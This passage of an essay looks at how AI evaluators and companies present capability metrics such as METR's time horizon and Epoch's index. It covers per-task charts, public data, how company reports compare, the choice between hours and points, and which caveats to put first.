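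Retiring a whole test would also discard the information it can still provide about weaker models. METR's 16-hour notice withdraws only the part of the scale that no longer works. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI put "old" in the title of the page for the uncorrected problems, where people who link to it will see the word.

### Results for each task

METR's page has a chart that shows each task as a dot, colored by how often the model succeeded, with the fitted curve drawn through the dots. This is probably the best way to correct people who think a model can do everything shorter than its horizon, because they can see the short tasks it failed and the long ones it completed. However, the chart doesn't show a confidence interval for the curve, so visitors who look only at the curve may trust it too much.

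METR also publishes the underlying results and its analysis code, but it keeps most of the tasks secret to stop developers from training on them. According to METR, the instructions and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks, about 15%. Outsiders can therefore check the statistics much more easily than they can check whether a task is fair or realistic.

Publishing the results has the best record of these practices, because outsiders have used them to learn things METR hadn't reported. Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch this way. In November 2026 ErnestScribbler used METR's data to account for the failed human attempts that METR discards, which raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

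ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data. If more skilled people did get the harder tasks, the times for long tasks are too short, so the strongest models' horizons are also too short and progress has been faster than the chart shows. A few more columns of data might settle this, but METR would have to make sure they didn't identify the people it had timed.

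### What AI companies report

The companies' own reports in 2026 mix good and bad practice. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra include competitors' models from Google and Anthropic, so readers can see which model leads on each test, even when it isn't OpenAI's. OpenAI also states how it chose each score from different effort settings. But it reports tiny leads without a margin of error, and for ARC-AGI-3 it featured the score from the more favorable setup, while the benchmark's owner published the scores from both setups.

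Some of these scores would be clearer as counts. If OpenAI wrote "40 of 41" instead of "97.6%" for the top tier of FrontierMath, readers would see at once how few problems the score is based on.

OpenAI and Google report less flattering results on tasks from their own employees. Naam criticized time-horizon forecasts using figures from an OpenAI post about research and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Such tasks are closer to real work than a benchmark is, but nobody outside the companies can inspect them.

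In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic used a vaguer phrase in place of its estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. Publishing the estimate with a range would have taken no more space. These reports cover different subjects, so readers can't use them to judge which company reports most carefully.

### Hours or points

Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon as "an intuitive measure of real-world capability compared to humans". It is expressed in units of time that everyone understands, and it spread far beyond specialists. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the time horizon chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including calls by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. They also cite Jacob Steinhardt's comparison of the chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that alerted people to climate change.

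The familiar unit also leads people to misread the time horizon. A reader who sees "12 hours" will think of 12 hours of their own work, or of a machine running overnight. The phrase "real-world capability" encourages these readings, even though METR now describes its tasks on its page as much cleaner than real work. A horizon also depends on which tasks METR chose, whereas anyone with the right instrument can measure the gas plotted in the Keeling Curve.

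The Epoch Capabilities Index uses points, so nobody takes a score of 166 to mean that a model can work for 166 hours. Epoch AI can also combine many benchmarks in the index because it doesn't have to know how long people need for each question. But a newcomer can't tell from the score what the model can do, and people misread indexes in other ways.

METR could report points instead of hours without changing the shape of its chart, since Nguyen and Fithian's unitless ability scores match its horizons almost exactly once rescaled. But for a general audience, hours with an example would be better, because most people would stop looking at a chart of points. "Half of the attempts at software tasks that take a newcomer a day, such as repairing a damaged neural network" is long, but it would make it harder for readers to substitute their own tasks for METR's.

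Evaluators could also headline the doubling time, because errors in the human times affect it less than they affect a single horizon. But the doubling time can be misread too, as when Coast FM turned one into "twice as good".

### Caveats in the image and the name

A screenshot of METR's chart omits the questions, the list of corrections and the per-task results. The 16-hour notice is more likely to be included because it is on the chart. The same is true of anything in the axis label, such as "software tasks" or "50% success", and of the version and date, which would let a reader check whether METR has since corrected the figure.

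Evaluators don't have room for every caveat, so they should start with the one that prevents the largest error. Applying a software horizon to visual computer use overstates the horizon there by a factor of 40 to 100. Mistaking Opus 4.5's 50% horizon for its 80% horizon overstates the 80% horizon by a factor of about 11. On those figures, evaluators should first say that the horizon is for software tasks, then give the success rate.

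METR has already made this change in one title. Its March 2025 blog post was called *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, but the paper is now called *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Adding "Software" addresses Marcus's complaint about posts that applied the result to tasks in general. Headline writers can still ignore the qualifier, and in November 2026 one announced that AI could finish "a Week's Worth of Human Work".

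METR's November update warned in its title that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America left that warning out of its headline but did mention the difference between checkable tasks and judgment. Perhaps journalists are more likely to keep a concrete limit than a general warning about measurement, but one headline is very little evidence.

Some would object that evaluators are the wrong people to blame. METR didn't write the posts that Marcus criticized. Newsroom America got the original doubling time wrong even though METR had published it, and OpenAI itself drew the misleading bars for GPT-5. Journalists and companies probably make most of the mistakes because they write most of what is published about these metrics, though nobody has counted.

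Evaluators still choose which result to put first. Nathan Witkin, who wanted METR to lead with its results on messier tasks, added in Transformer that METR's work would then have had much less impact. Even if the press causes most of the errors, the evaluator is in the best position to prevent them, because thousands of people copy the same image, which METR has to fix only once.

### Practices with experiments behind them

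The experiments on charts about other subjects support drawing error bars on the chart instead of putting the margin in the text below, giving numerical ranges, describing growth by its doubling time, and adding clear labels and a short explanation to a logarithmic axis. METR already uses some of these methods, since it draws intervals and quotes doubling times. The experiments would equally support a company adding margins of error to its launch charts.

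Only reasoning supports the questions and answers, the 16-hour notice, the list of corrections, the 80% horizon, the rank spread, the diagnostic plots and the checklists. The reasoning is mostly good, and several of these practices take so little effort that it would make no sense to wait for an experiment. The rank spread and the diagnostic plots should be tested first, because readers have to learn a new kind of display to use them, and Arena's own rule for ties shows how easily a reader could misread one.
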